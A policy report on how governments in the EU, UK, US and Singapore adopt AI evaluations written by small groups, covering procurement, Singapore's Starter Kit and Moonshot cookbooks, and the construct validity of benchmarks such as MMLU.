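# AI evaluations written by small groups and adopted by governments: validity and legitimacy

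## What an AI evaluation is and how governments come to rely on one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Researchers wrote most existing evaluations to compare models. Governments now also rely on them to advise companies, choose software for public offices, check whether a developer obeys the law, and decide which models fall under special rules. The test was usually written by a small group, such as a handful of authors, one contractor, one standards committee or one unit inside an agency, because good questions take specialist knowledge that few people have. But an official decision based on such a test can affect millions of people who had no part in writing it.

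When a government relies on an AI evaluation, it raises questions of validity (whether the test measures what officials think it measures) and legitimacy (whether the people who wrote it and apply it have the right to settle the matter).

Some people use "evaluation" to mean only tests of an AI model and its outputs, while others include studies of what happens to users after a company releases the model, according to *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on technology and society. The broader sense is more useful to governments, which care about both. A benchmark is a type of evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of scoring them.

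### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether chatbots can warn patients about dangerous combinations of medicines, and asks three pharmacists to write a benchmark. This ability is the construct, the abstract property the test is supposed to measure. The pharmacists can't observe it directly, only answers to particular questions, so they write 200 items. Each item lists a patient's prescriptions and asks which of four warnings applies.

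They also record the correct letter for every item, and these letters form the answer key. Writing the key takes more judgement than one might expect, because pharmacists disagree about whether certain pairs of drugs are risky enough to deserve a warning. Every model tested is scored against whichever answer is in the key.

A grader, which may be a person or software, then compares the model's answers with the key. When each answer is one of four letters, a simple program can do this. The program can let the model write out its answer or, as El Filali and Bedar explain in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), it can count the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as the answer. The second method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it may give too high a score to a model that happens to suit the format.

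A real patient would not give the chatbot four options to choose from. If the ministry wants warnings in the chatbot's own words, no simple rule will recognise every good answer, so the pharmacists have to write a rubric, a scale that spells out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Human experts can apply the rubric, slowly and at some expense. Another language model can apply it quickly, but El Filali and Bedar warn that its marks will carry its own biases. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to check a sample of the model's marks against human ones. The network, which brings together official testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, also notes that automating the marking can lead a team to test what a machine can mark easily instead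 of what the team wanted to know.

To score a model, evaluators often ask each question several times, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a chatbot gives the right warning on one try in five. It scores 1 on that question if the rule credits any success, 0.2 if the rule averages the tries, and 0 if the rule goes by the majority. The International Network lists all three rules and points out that the choice changes what the score measures. A patient asks once, so the average is probably the right rule for the ministry. An agency worried about a criminal who keeps trying might reasonably prefer the rule that credits any success.

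Last, the ministry announces a threshold, the score at which an official consequence follows. It will recommend only chatbots that score 90 percent or more. The number depends on how many missed warnings the ministry is willing to accept, which can't be worked out from the items or the key. Pharmacists have no special authority on that choice.

If the 200 items are public, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or accidentally, and the score will then partly reflect memory. The usual defence is to keep some items, called held-out items, unpublished. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this in a voluntary programme where developers run their models on blind data for image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). Keeping items unpublished also prevents outsiders from checking them.

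This report also refers often to two other kinds of evaluation, red teaming and uplift studies. In red teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it in any way they can think of, rather than from a fixed list of questions. An uplift study measures how much a model adds by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it, perhaps with only an internet search. For the pharmacists' problem, an uplift study would test whether patients with the chatbot avoid dangerous combinations more often than patients without it, which is much closer to what the ministry cares about. Official guidance on such studies is still at an early stage, and NIST is taking comments on a draft until February 2027. Benchmarks remain more common because they are comparatively cheap to run and easy to repeat on the next model.

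### The official bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) lists developing and running evaluations of advanced AI among the institute's three core functions. The institute also maintains Inspect, a software framework that comes with many public benchmarks.

Its American counterpart is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.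 They also include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is an unusual duty for a testing laboratory.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It can compel a developer to make a model available for testing.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains testing tools, including Moonshot, which, like Inspect, comes with a set of benchmarks.

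The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards written by committees of experts. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) cooperates with ISO under a formal agreement and, as Paskov and colleagues note, has a permanent place on the forum that advises the European Commission on the AI Act.

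### Degrees of adoption

A government adopts a test when it relies on it. The more directly an official consequence depends on the test's result, the greater the reliance, whether the consequence is mild or severe.

Voluntary guidance is the weakest degree of government reliance on an evaluation. In January 2026 NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that gives advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The advice is mostly about method, but particular tests can still gain official standing indirectly. The International Network tells new evaluators to begin with a survey of public benchmarks and mentions that Inspect and Moonshot include many of them, so whoever decides what goes into those two packages has some influence over what the next evaluator measures. A developer can ignore all of this without legal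 penalty, although its customers may start asking for results. If results are published, the public may find them easier to compare.

Governments also rely on evaluations when they buy AI systems. In March 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre agreed to support testing for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. The tests are for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI systems before adopting them. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the centre would both select and interpret the benchmarks. A developer whose models do badly can still sell to everyone else but may lose federal business, so it has a good reason to tune its models to the chosen tests. The public is affected indirectly, since an official may answer a citizen's letter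 with help from a model that was adopted because it did well on a test the citizen has never heard of.

A supervisor can also use tests to investigate. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly dangers on the scale of the whole Union. The office may run the evaluation itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out what the testers can demand. They can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it does not learn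 what they asked the model.

A developer can no longer decline, as it could with guidance or purchasing, and refusing access can bring a fine. It may object that an expert lacks the required independence or competence. As Paskov and colleagues read the Act, bad results could lead to requests for more information, demands for safety measures, removal of the model from the market or, in extreme cases, fines. The public gets a check on what companies say about their own products, though its quality depends on the tests that the office and its experts choose. An investigator can still compare a doubtful score with other evidence and give it little weight.

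That freedom shrinks at the strongest degree, where a test result triggers a legal or official status. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge using technical tools, including benchmarks. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This number is easier to determine than a model's abilities but is only a proxy for them, so Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for benchmarks to supplement it.

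Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score, so these must come from elsewhere. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes one proposal. It applies principal components analysis to a varied set of existing benchmarks. This statistical method looks for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Those combinations serve as a general measure of capability, and models that score high enough on it count as having high-impact capabilities. If the Commission adopted something similar, tests that academics wrote for their own purposes would help decide a company's legal position. El Filali and Bedar observe that developers of such models must, among other duties, evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols that the Act does not define, so a high score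 on some benchmarks would oblige a developer to run others.

The United States gives some AI models an official status based on a classified test. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This access is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves a gap if major developers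 do not take part. The American test sits at the top of the scale because an official status depends on it, even though that status compels a developer to do much less than an ordinary European investigation can. The status affects which models the government sees before release, but the public cannot inspect the test behind it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute ranked official uses of evaluations by how workable they were, with exploratory research first, investigation second, and licensing or mandatory testing before release last. Its evidence was a literature review and conversations with 16 experts in early 2024, and the methods have developed since. Neither the European classification nor the American designation is a licence. But the reason for the ranking still matters. The institute found that most risk tests came out of research and that only a few aimed to assess how a model behaves in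 real use.

### Validity and legitimacy

A test is valid for a given purpose to the extent that evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct. An authority's decisions are legitimate if they are rightful by some stated standard, such as whether the affected people had a say or the officials followed a fair and open procedure. Theorists dispute the details of both. Validity and legitimacy can influence each other, since some accounts of legitimacy also count good results in an authority's favour. Either can also be present without the other, as four different histories of the health ministry's benchmark would illustrate.

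In one country, parliament has told the ministry to test medical chatbots. Pharmacists draft the questions, patients and developers comment on the draft and the passing score, and a developer who fails can ask for a review. This process gives the test legitimacy. The test also has validity, because a trial in clinics then finds that high-scoring chatbots miss fewer dangerous drug combinations.

Suppose that an official with no mandate copies the items from a quiz that a chatbot company wrote for its own advertising, and sets the threshold just below that company's score. Suppose also that nobody has compared the scores with patient outcomes. This test would have neither validity nor legitimacy.

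A contractor might do far better work in private. It studies thousands of hospital records, writes excellent items, and shows that the scores predict harmful mistakes. It then sets the threshold itself without telling anyone how, and the ministry enforces the result with no legal basis and no way to object. The test is valid, but a developer whose chatbot fails it, or a patient who loses a chatbot she relied on, can accept all of the contractor's measurements and still ask who gave the contractor the right to decide.

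Alternatively, the ministry might follow proper procedure, with a clear law, open hearings and a right of appeal, but the committee writes 200 textbook questions. Chatbots answer nearly all of them correctly, then miss the same drug combinations when a patient misspells a medicine or forgets to mention one. This test is legitimate but not valid. It needs different questions rather than more hearings, while better questions would not fix the contractor's test.

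## How a test moves from a research paper into government use

A government that needs an AI evaluation can pick one that researchers have already published, pay someone to write one, or have its own staff write it. Singapore began with published evaluations, the European Commission hired contractors, and the United Kingdom set up an institute with its own researchers. All three now mix these methods. Some official tests come from other sources, such as ISO and IEC committees, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, and the joint research agreement that produced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark.

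### Picking published tests in Singapore

In October 2023, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a catalogue of language-model evaluations. It sorted published tests by subject and proposed a baseline set for developers to run. At that point, the two organisations were mainly selecting tests that other people had written.

The two bodies then tried testing real products in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which involved more than 30 companies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes several of the trials. At Changi Airport, the testing company Prism Eval attacked a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. Its software wrote a hostile prompt, had a language model score the reply, and kept rewriting the prompt to get a worse reply. Another company, Asenion, tested a Taiwanese tool that scores job applicants. Asenion invented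 candidates who gave the same answers but differed in gender and race, then checked whether any group's success rate fell below 80 percent of the reference group's, a rule of thumb that US regulators use. Neither company relied on a fixed set of published questions.

IMDA released version 1.0 of the Starter Kit in January 2026, drawing on the pilot and a public consultation. The kit is voluntary and covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs that try to override an application's safeguards). IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as fair or confidential depends on the application. It names ten "core benchmarks" for the other three risks.

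IMDA was still writing five of the ten tests when the kit came out. These five cover facts about Singapore, Singapore's law, facts about Southeast Asia, and undesirable content in both settings. Of the other five, two came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and one each from Meta, Microsoft and the security company Lakera. The programme started with choosing tests from the literature and now also involves writing them, mostly to cover local facts and sensitivities that the imported tests miss.

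Companies can run the recommended tests in Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source tool. A "recipe" in Moonshot pairs a set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and a "cookbook" is a bundle of recipes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists these tests:

| Cookbook | Test | Who wrote it | Prompts | What marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU | Hendrycks and colleagues | 17,487 | Exact match with the key |
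| Hallucination | Facts About Singapore | In-house | 276 | Exact match with the key |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate, nine categories of harm | MLCommons | 900 | Llama Guard 2, a language model |
| Undesirable content | RealToxicityPrompts | Gehman and colleagues | 198,884 | A toxicity classifier |
| Undesirable content | Singapore Safety Questions | Not named | 59 | A Llama Guard model |
| Data disclosure | AILuminate, privacy category | MLCommons | 100 | GPT-4o, a language model |
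| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval, prompt injections | Meta | 251 | GPT-4o |

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020 to measure how much academic and professional knowledge language models had picked up in training. Samuel Gehman and colleagues wanted to know how easily a model produces abusive language, so they cut sentences from the web in half and had models finish them. Meta wrote CyberSecEval to probe the security risks of language models. None of them was writing a test for a government. AILuminate is different because the AI Verify Foundation was already working with MLCommons on "globally aligned" safety benchmarks, according to the foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, and offered an early version in Moonshot.

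To get a grade, a developer connects its application to Moonshot, picks a cookbook and decides how many of the prompts to run. Moonshot marks each answer, calculates a score and converts it into a letter from A to E. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* explains that people who build their own recipes can choose the grading scale. For ready-made recipes, the instructions in the Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* give no cut-offs. An application that scores 82 would get an A if the cut-off for an A is 80, but a B if it is 90.

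The instructions also leave open how to combine several tests into one score. This matters a great deal for undesirable content, where RealToxicityPrompts supplies all but 959 of the 199,843 prompts. Suppose a company runs every prompt, and its application answers all of them acceptably except 50 of the 100 about chemical, nuclear and similar weapons. Those failures lower the final score by about 0.03 percentage points if all the prompts are pooled, but by 3.6 points if the score is an average of the cookbook's 14 tests.

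The foundation tells users to treat the letter grades as indicative and to judge for themselves what is acceptable. IMDA also lets each organisation set its own passing mark. For the government's own chatbots, however, its technology agency, GovTech, has set a default threshold of 95 percent safe responses. The threshold is part of Litmus, a testing service with 1,600 prompts that GovTech offers to public agencies, and each agency can change it.

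### Hiring contractors in the European Union

The AI Office has strong legal powers to test models but few staff to do it. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2025 it sought outside help through a tender, and the notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, offered six contracts. Together they were worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

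Five lots each cover one kind of risk. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budgets for four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, €1.8 million
- cyberattacks, €2 million
- loss of human control over AI systems, €1.8 million
- harmful manipulation, €1.2 million

That leaves about €2.3 million for the fifth lot, on sociotechnical risks, and a sixth, which covers software, cloud support and a method for testing AI agents.

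For each risk, the contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to develop testable scenarios of how a harm might come about and to propose thresholds. The contractor then adapts published evaluations to those scenarios and writes new ones, which stay private to the Commission. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, runs red teaming or uplift studies on request, and briefs the office on new models and incidents. How much of each task the contractor does varies by lot. The same contractor may therefore help to define a danger, write the test for it and suggest the score at which the office should be concerned. The AI Office makes the official decisions, but it will rely on the contractor's expertise at each step.

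FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, leads the consortium on CBRN risk. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling. It also names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for engineering. Over three years, the consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies, and assessments of leading models. Its red teaming will examine how far AI could help bad actors get or use CBRN weapons.

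SecureBio will adapt tests it has already written, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the European Commission's framework and write others to fill the gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It will also measure how human experts do on the same questions, so that the office can compare models' scores with theirs. This is SecureBio's second large government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre at NIST. The Commission and the US government are therefore buying biological tests from the same small organisation. That might make their results easier to compare, but any threat SecureBio overlooks could be missing from both sets of tests.

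The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its contract runs to the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit". The firm had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The winners of the lots on cyberattacks, loss of control and agent testing, and the lead contractor on manipulation, are harder to identify from public announcements. FAR.AI does red teaming on manipulation as a subcontractor.

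The European Commission may not want to depend on contractors permanently. In a press release about AI and cybersecurity, it promised a separate call to establish an EU evaluation capacity and "foster homegrown expertise" (European Commission, 2026).

### Building tests in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built many of the tools it uses for testing, including Inspect, an open-source framework. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of items, a "solver" that controls how the model tackles each item (for example, with a single prompt or as an agent with tools), and a "scorer" that marks the result. Anyone who has the items can rerun the evaluation, change one part and see how the result changes.

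The institute has often gone to outside suppliers for questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. In January 2024 DSIT gave FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, an eight-week contract worth £235,084 for biology evaluations in which the model can use tools, without holding a competition (DSIT, 2024). DSIT's *AI Safety Institute: LLM Bio Benchmarking* concerns a more ambitious purchase, a suite of automated benchmarks for "the full range" of relevant chemical and biological capabilities.

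Under DSIT's chemistry contract, *AISI ChemBio*, the supplier writes the questions and marking rubrics and finds human experts, some to take the test for comparison and some to grade answers. The institute, which the department's notices call AISI, pays £950,000 for this work, and the supplier follows its detailed guidance.

The institute also buys uplift studies. DSIT commissioned a randomised trial in which people with different levels of biology training carry out a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a language model or a human expert. Including the expert is a clever choice because the trial can then measure how close the model's help comes to an expert's, as well as how far it exceeds a search engine's.

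The biggest of these purchases is for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Rethink Priorities UK won the £5 million contract in July 2025, at double the department's first estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The department received 18 bids and scored them 70 percent on quality, 20 percent on price and 10 percent on "social value". By contrast, AISI spent about £64,000 on an outside review of its own methods for assessing risk.

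The British tests are in-house in the sense that the institute directs them, but outsiders sometimes write them. Outsiders also write test items for the AI Office. The British institute already has a framework for running the items and specifies what it wants from each supplier, while the AI Office has asked its contractors to help work out what to test.

### What MMLU is supposed to measure

A published test can acquire a new purpose when an official body adopts it, even if nobody changes a question. MMLU is a good example because it turns up in so many places. Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* calls it probably the most influential language-model benchmark to date. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singapore's official material and the original paper describe its purpose in different ways:

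| Where MMLU appears | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| Original paper, 2020 | Knowledge that a model acquired in training |
| Starter Kit, version 1.0 | General knowledge and reasoning |
| Moonshot's leaderboard cookbook | Model capabilities |
| Moonshot's hallucination cookbook | Factual accuracy, as a test for hallucination |
| Moonshot's medical cookbook (six subjects only) | Answering healthcare questions |

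The AI Verify Foundation's *List of Cookbooks* includes the same recipe in both the leaderboard and hallucination cookbooks. A developer could run it once and report the score as evidence both that its model is capable and that the model doesn't make things up.

Getting a question wrong on MMLU is different from making something up. A chatbot might invent a court case when a lawyer asks for precedents, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can only choose among the answers it is given. It may choose the wrong one because it doesn't know the answer, misreads the question or guesses badly. A model that declines to answer because it isn't sure gets the same zero as one that is confidently wrong.

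In IMDA's defence, it calls the risk "hallucination and inaccuracy" in version 1.0 of the kit, which covers a wrong answer about anatomy. IMDA also encourages developers to write their own questions for specialised applications. But the cookbook is still called hallucination, and a customer who sees a good grade there will probably take the word in its ordinary sense. The grade may not tell them much anyway, because Apollo Research's list, which is no longer new, already described MMLU as potentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

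The AI Verify Foundation changed the description of RealToxicityPrompts. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* explains that the test measures how often a model continues a sentence fragment with text that a classifier flags as toxic. The foundation's *List of Recipes* describes it as measuring the ability to identify toxic sentences, but a model could be excellent at spotting abuse and still write it. Moonshot does run the classifier on what the model writes, so the score should be sound. However, an agency that wanted a chatbot to moderate an online forum might choose this test in the mistaken belief that it measures how well a model detects toxic posts.

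WinoBias kept its name and its sentences when it moved into government use, but its answer key effectively changed. Each sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, and IMDA's Starter Kit describes the test as a check on whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide which one. The recipe in Moonshot treats a refusal to answer as correct, so a model that works out the pronoun correctly without using stereotypes would presumably lose marks.

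A test can reasonably be put to a new purpose if evidence supports it, just as doctors use many drugs for conditions the inventors never had in mind, after a trial. For MMLU, that would be evidence that applications with high scores invent fewer facts in ordinary use, but neither the kit nor the cookbooks cite any.

### Caveats, versions and corrections

IMDA put many warnings in the Starter Kit, including that testing a free-form chatbot with only multiple-choice questions would not produce meaningful results, that AILuminate is not localised to Singapore or its neighbours, and that an application may look safe simply because it refuses most requests. The foundation recommends reading the kit alongside the cookbooks, but someone who goes straight to the tool may never see those warnings. They may also come away with the opposite impression about refusals, because the foundation tells users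 of the MLCommons tests, in its general list of cookbooks, that a high refusal rate means the system is performing very well.

The kit and the tool also no longer match. The foundation's pages for the cookbooks describe a Starter Kit with four risks, while version 1.0 has five. IMDA lists version 4 of Meta's CyberSecEval as available in Moonshot, but the cookbook page describes version 3 and mentions a coming upgrade. One of the foundation's pages lists 14 tests in the undesirable content cookbook and another lists four, so two companies could both report an A for undesirable content after running rather different sets of tests.

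The worst mismatch concerns data leakage. In version 1.0, IMDA explains that generic public benchmarks will not cover this risk, because it depends on which customer records or internal documents a particular application can access. Moonshot's data disclosure cookbook nevertheless consists of 100 generic prompts from AILuminate. The foundation uses this cookbook as the worked example in its instructions, and the model in that example gets an A.

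It helps when people who adapt a dataset document their choices. Stanford AIMS does this for its copy of RealToxicityPrompts, which has 2,006 items and uses five answers per prompt. It warns that its results are not directly comparable with the original ones, which used 25. By contrast, the foundation lists 198,884 prompts, about twice as many as the original dataset, and doesn't explain where the rest came from.

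Any collection this large will contain mistakes, and someone has to be responsible for fixing them. In the Starter Kit cookbooks, the entry for the test on child sexual exploitation repeats the entry for sex-related crimes word for word and never mentions children. This is probably a copying error, harmless if the prompts themselves are right, but a reader who noticed it would have trouble finding out whom to tell. Singapore AISI's *List of Datasets* gives each dataset's licence and a link to its source, but has no column for the version copied or the person who maintains it. If Hendrycks or Gehman corrected an answer or withdrew an item, the list would not show whether Singapore's copy had changed too.

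Commissioning a test should make it easier to deal with bad questions while the contract lasts. SecureBio's contract includes quality assurance, so the AI Office will know whom to contact about a bad virology question. But the office and its contractors will have to find the bad questions themselves in the tests that stay private to the Commission.

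## Construct validity: whether the test measures what it names

The same MMLU questions can be a good test of general knowledge and a poor test of hallucination. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained what it takes to show that a test measures such a thing, and AI evaluators have borrowed the term and much of the reasoning.

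### Where the idea comes from

A test is easy to validate if it is only meant to predict something observable. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict how much their palms will sweat.

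Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers. But they have almost no relationship with social class or career aims, which would be odd if the test measured ambition. The case for anxiety depends on several results together, with correlations appearing where a theory of anxiety predicts them and not elsewhere.

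Cronbach and Meehl used the term "construct validation" for checking whether a test measures what it names. They thought it necessary whenever no existing measure fully captures the quality being tested. "Ability to help a novice make a weapon" is such a quality, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has it.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of test scores, and that the consequences of using a test also bear on its validity. Suppose a school holds back five-year-olds who do badly on a readiness test. To justify this use of the scores, the school needs evidence that those children do better with the extra year than they would have without it, not just evidence that low scorers later get low marks.

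In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified, and that each needs its own methods. The distinction is useful for governments because a ministry can interpret a score correctly and still use it unwisely.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a practical way to keep track of both. Whoever relies on a test writes out every inference between a response and a decision, then looks for evidence for each. There are usually four:

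- Scoring: the mark reflects how good the response was.
- Generalisation: the marks on these items show how the test-taker would do on other items of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: performance on such items reflects the construct outside the test.
- Decision: that level of the construct justifies the action.

If one inference fails, better evidence for the other three won't rescue the conclusion.

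### Kinds of evidence

Content validity concerns whether a test's items cover the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics exam that AI developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

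Criterion validity means that scores agree with a more trusted measure, taken at the same time or later. Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes an experiment that compared these simulated customers with real ones in four countries. Tests with simulated customers underestimated how well agents did on hard tasks and overestimated how well they did on moderately difficult ones.

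Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Suppose human annotators count the demeaning remarks about social groups in a chatbot's replies. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest comparing the annotators' counts with those of a classifier trained to spot the same kinds of remark. If the counts differ widely, at least one is wrong.

Discriminant validity means that scores do not track things they should have nothing to do with. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some mathematics scores fail this requirement because they correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. A model that had mastered arithmetic would do as well with rare numbers as with common ones.

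Reliability differs from validity: a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, even though it is wrong. Caban reports a similar problem in an AI benchmark, where an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks. Scoring software that applies a fixed rule would award those passes every time, so checking its consistency would not reveal the problem.

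A valid test needs reliable marking, and raw agreement between markers can overstate reliability. If two markers each pass 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected from chance. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no such measure. He chose the papers to illustrate the main ways evaluations fail, so the share across the field may be lower.

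### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark authors attend to construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, going back to 2018 for three of the conferences and to 2020 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then discarded off-topic papers, such as those on computing speed. Finally, 29 expert reviewers went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

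For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the authors meant to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Picked items to cover a defined range of tasks, at least in part | 55.2% |
| Picked items at random from such a range, at least in part | 17.1% |
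| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures its construct | 53.4% |

Of the definitions counted in the first row, 47.8 percent were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that was easy to get, and in another 27 percent, some of them did.

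The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, blurs one of these findings by describing around half of the benchmarks as aiming at abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them. A definition can be clear and still contested. For example, a benchmark author might define a harmful answer as one that breaks the law of a named country. Readers would understand that definition, but many would disagree with it. Better drafting fixes a vague definition, but it doesn't settle who gets to choose a contested one.

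The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, it would take many coding mistakes to turn 16 percent into a majority. The bigger limitation for governments is that the review covers conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves and can't cover the private ones that contractors write for the AI Office.

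Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school word problems from 2021:

1. Define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately. GSM8K's authors attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but didn't work out how much each contributes.
2. Measure nothing else. The problems also require arithmetic, so the authors gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build this into the benchmark so that every model gets the same help.
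3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Reworded versions of each problem would show whether a model depends on the phrasing.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from elsewhere. GSM8K's authors wrote theirs from scratch.
5. Prepare for models that have seen the items in training. Models did much worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which suggests that many had.
6. Use statistics to compare models. The authors did, with repeated runs and standard deviations.
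7. Study the errors. They didn't, but other researchers later sorted the mistakes into types and used the results to improve models.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its construct. GSM8K is a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, and a doubtful one of "logical reasoning".

The recommendations come with a checklist that regulators can also use. MMLU's entry in Singapore's hallucination cookbook would fail the first item, which requires a precise definition of what the test measures.

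### Starting from the concept or from the claim

Wallach and colleagues think problems begin when researchers go straight from a word to a test. They put two stages in between, borrowed from political science. The first is the "background concept", which is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". Researchers narrow this to a "systematized concept", an explicit definition tied to things one can observe. For example, they might pick particular groups, such as women or people with disabilities, and count phrases that compare those groups to animals, objects or diseases. They then build instruments, such as instructions for annotators and rules for adding up the counts, and use these to produce measurements.

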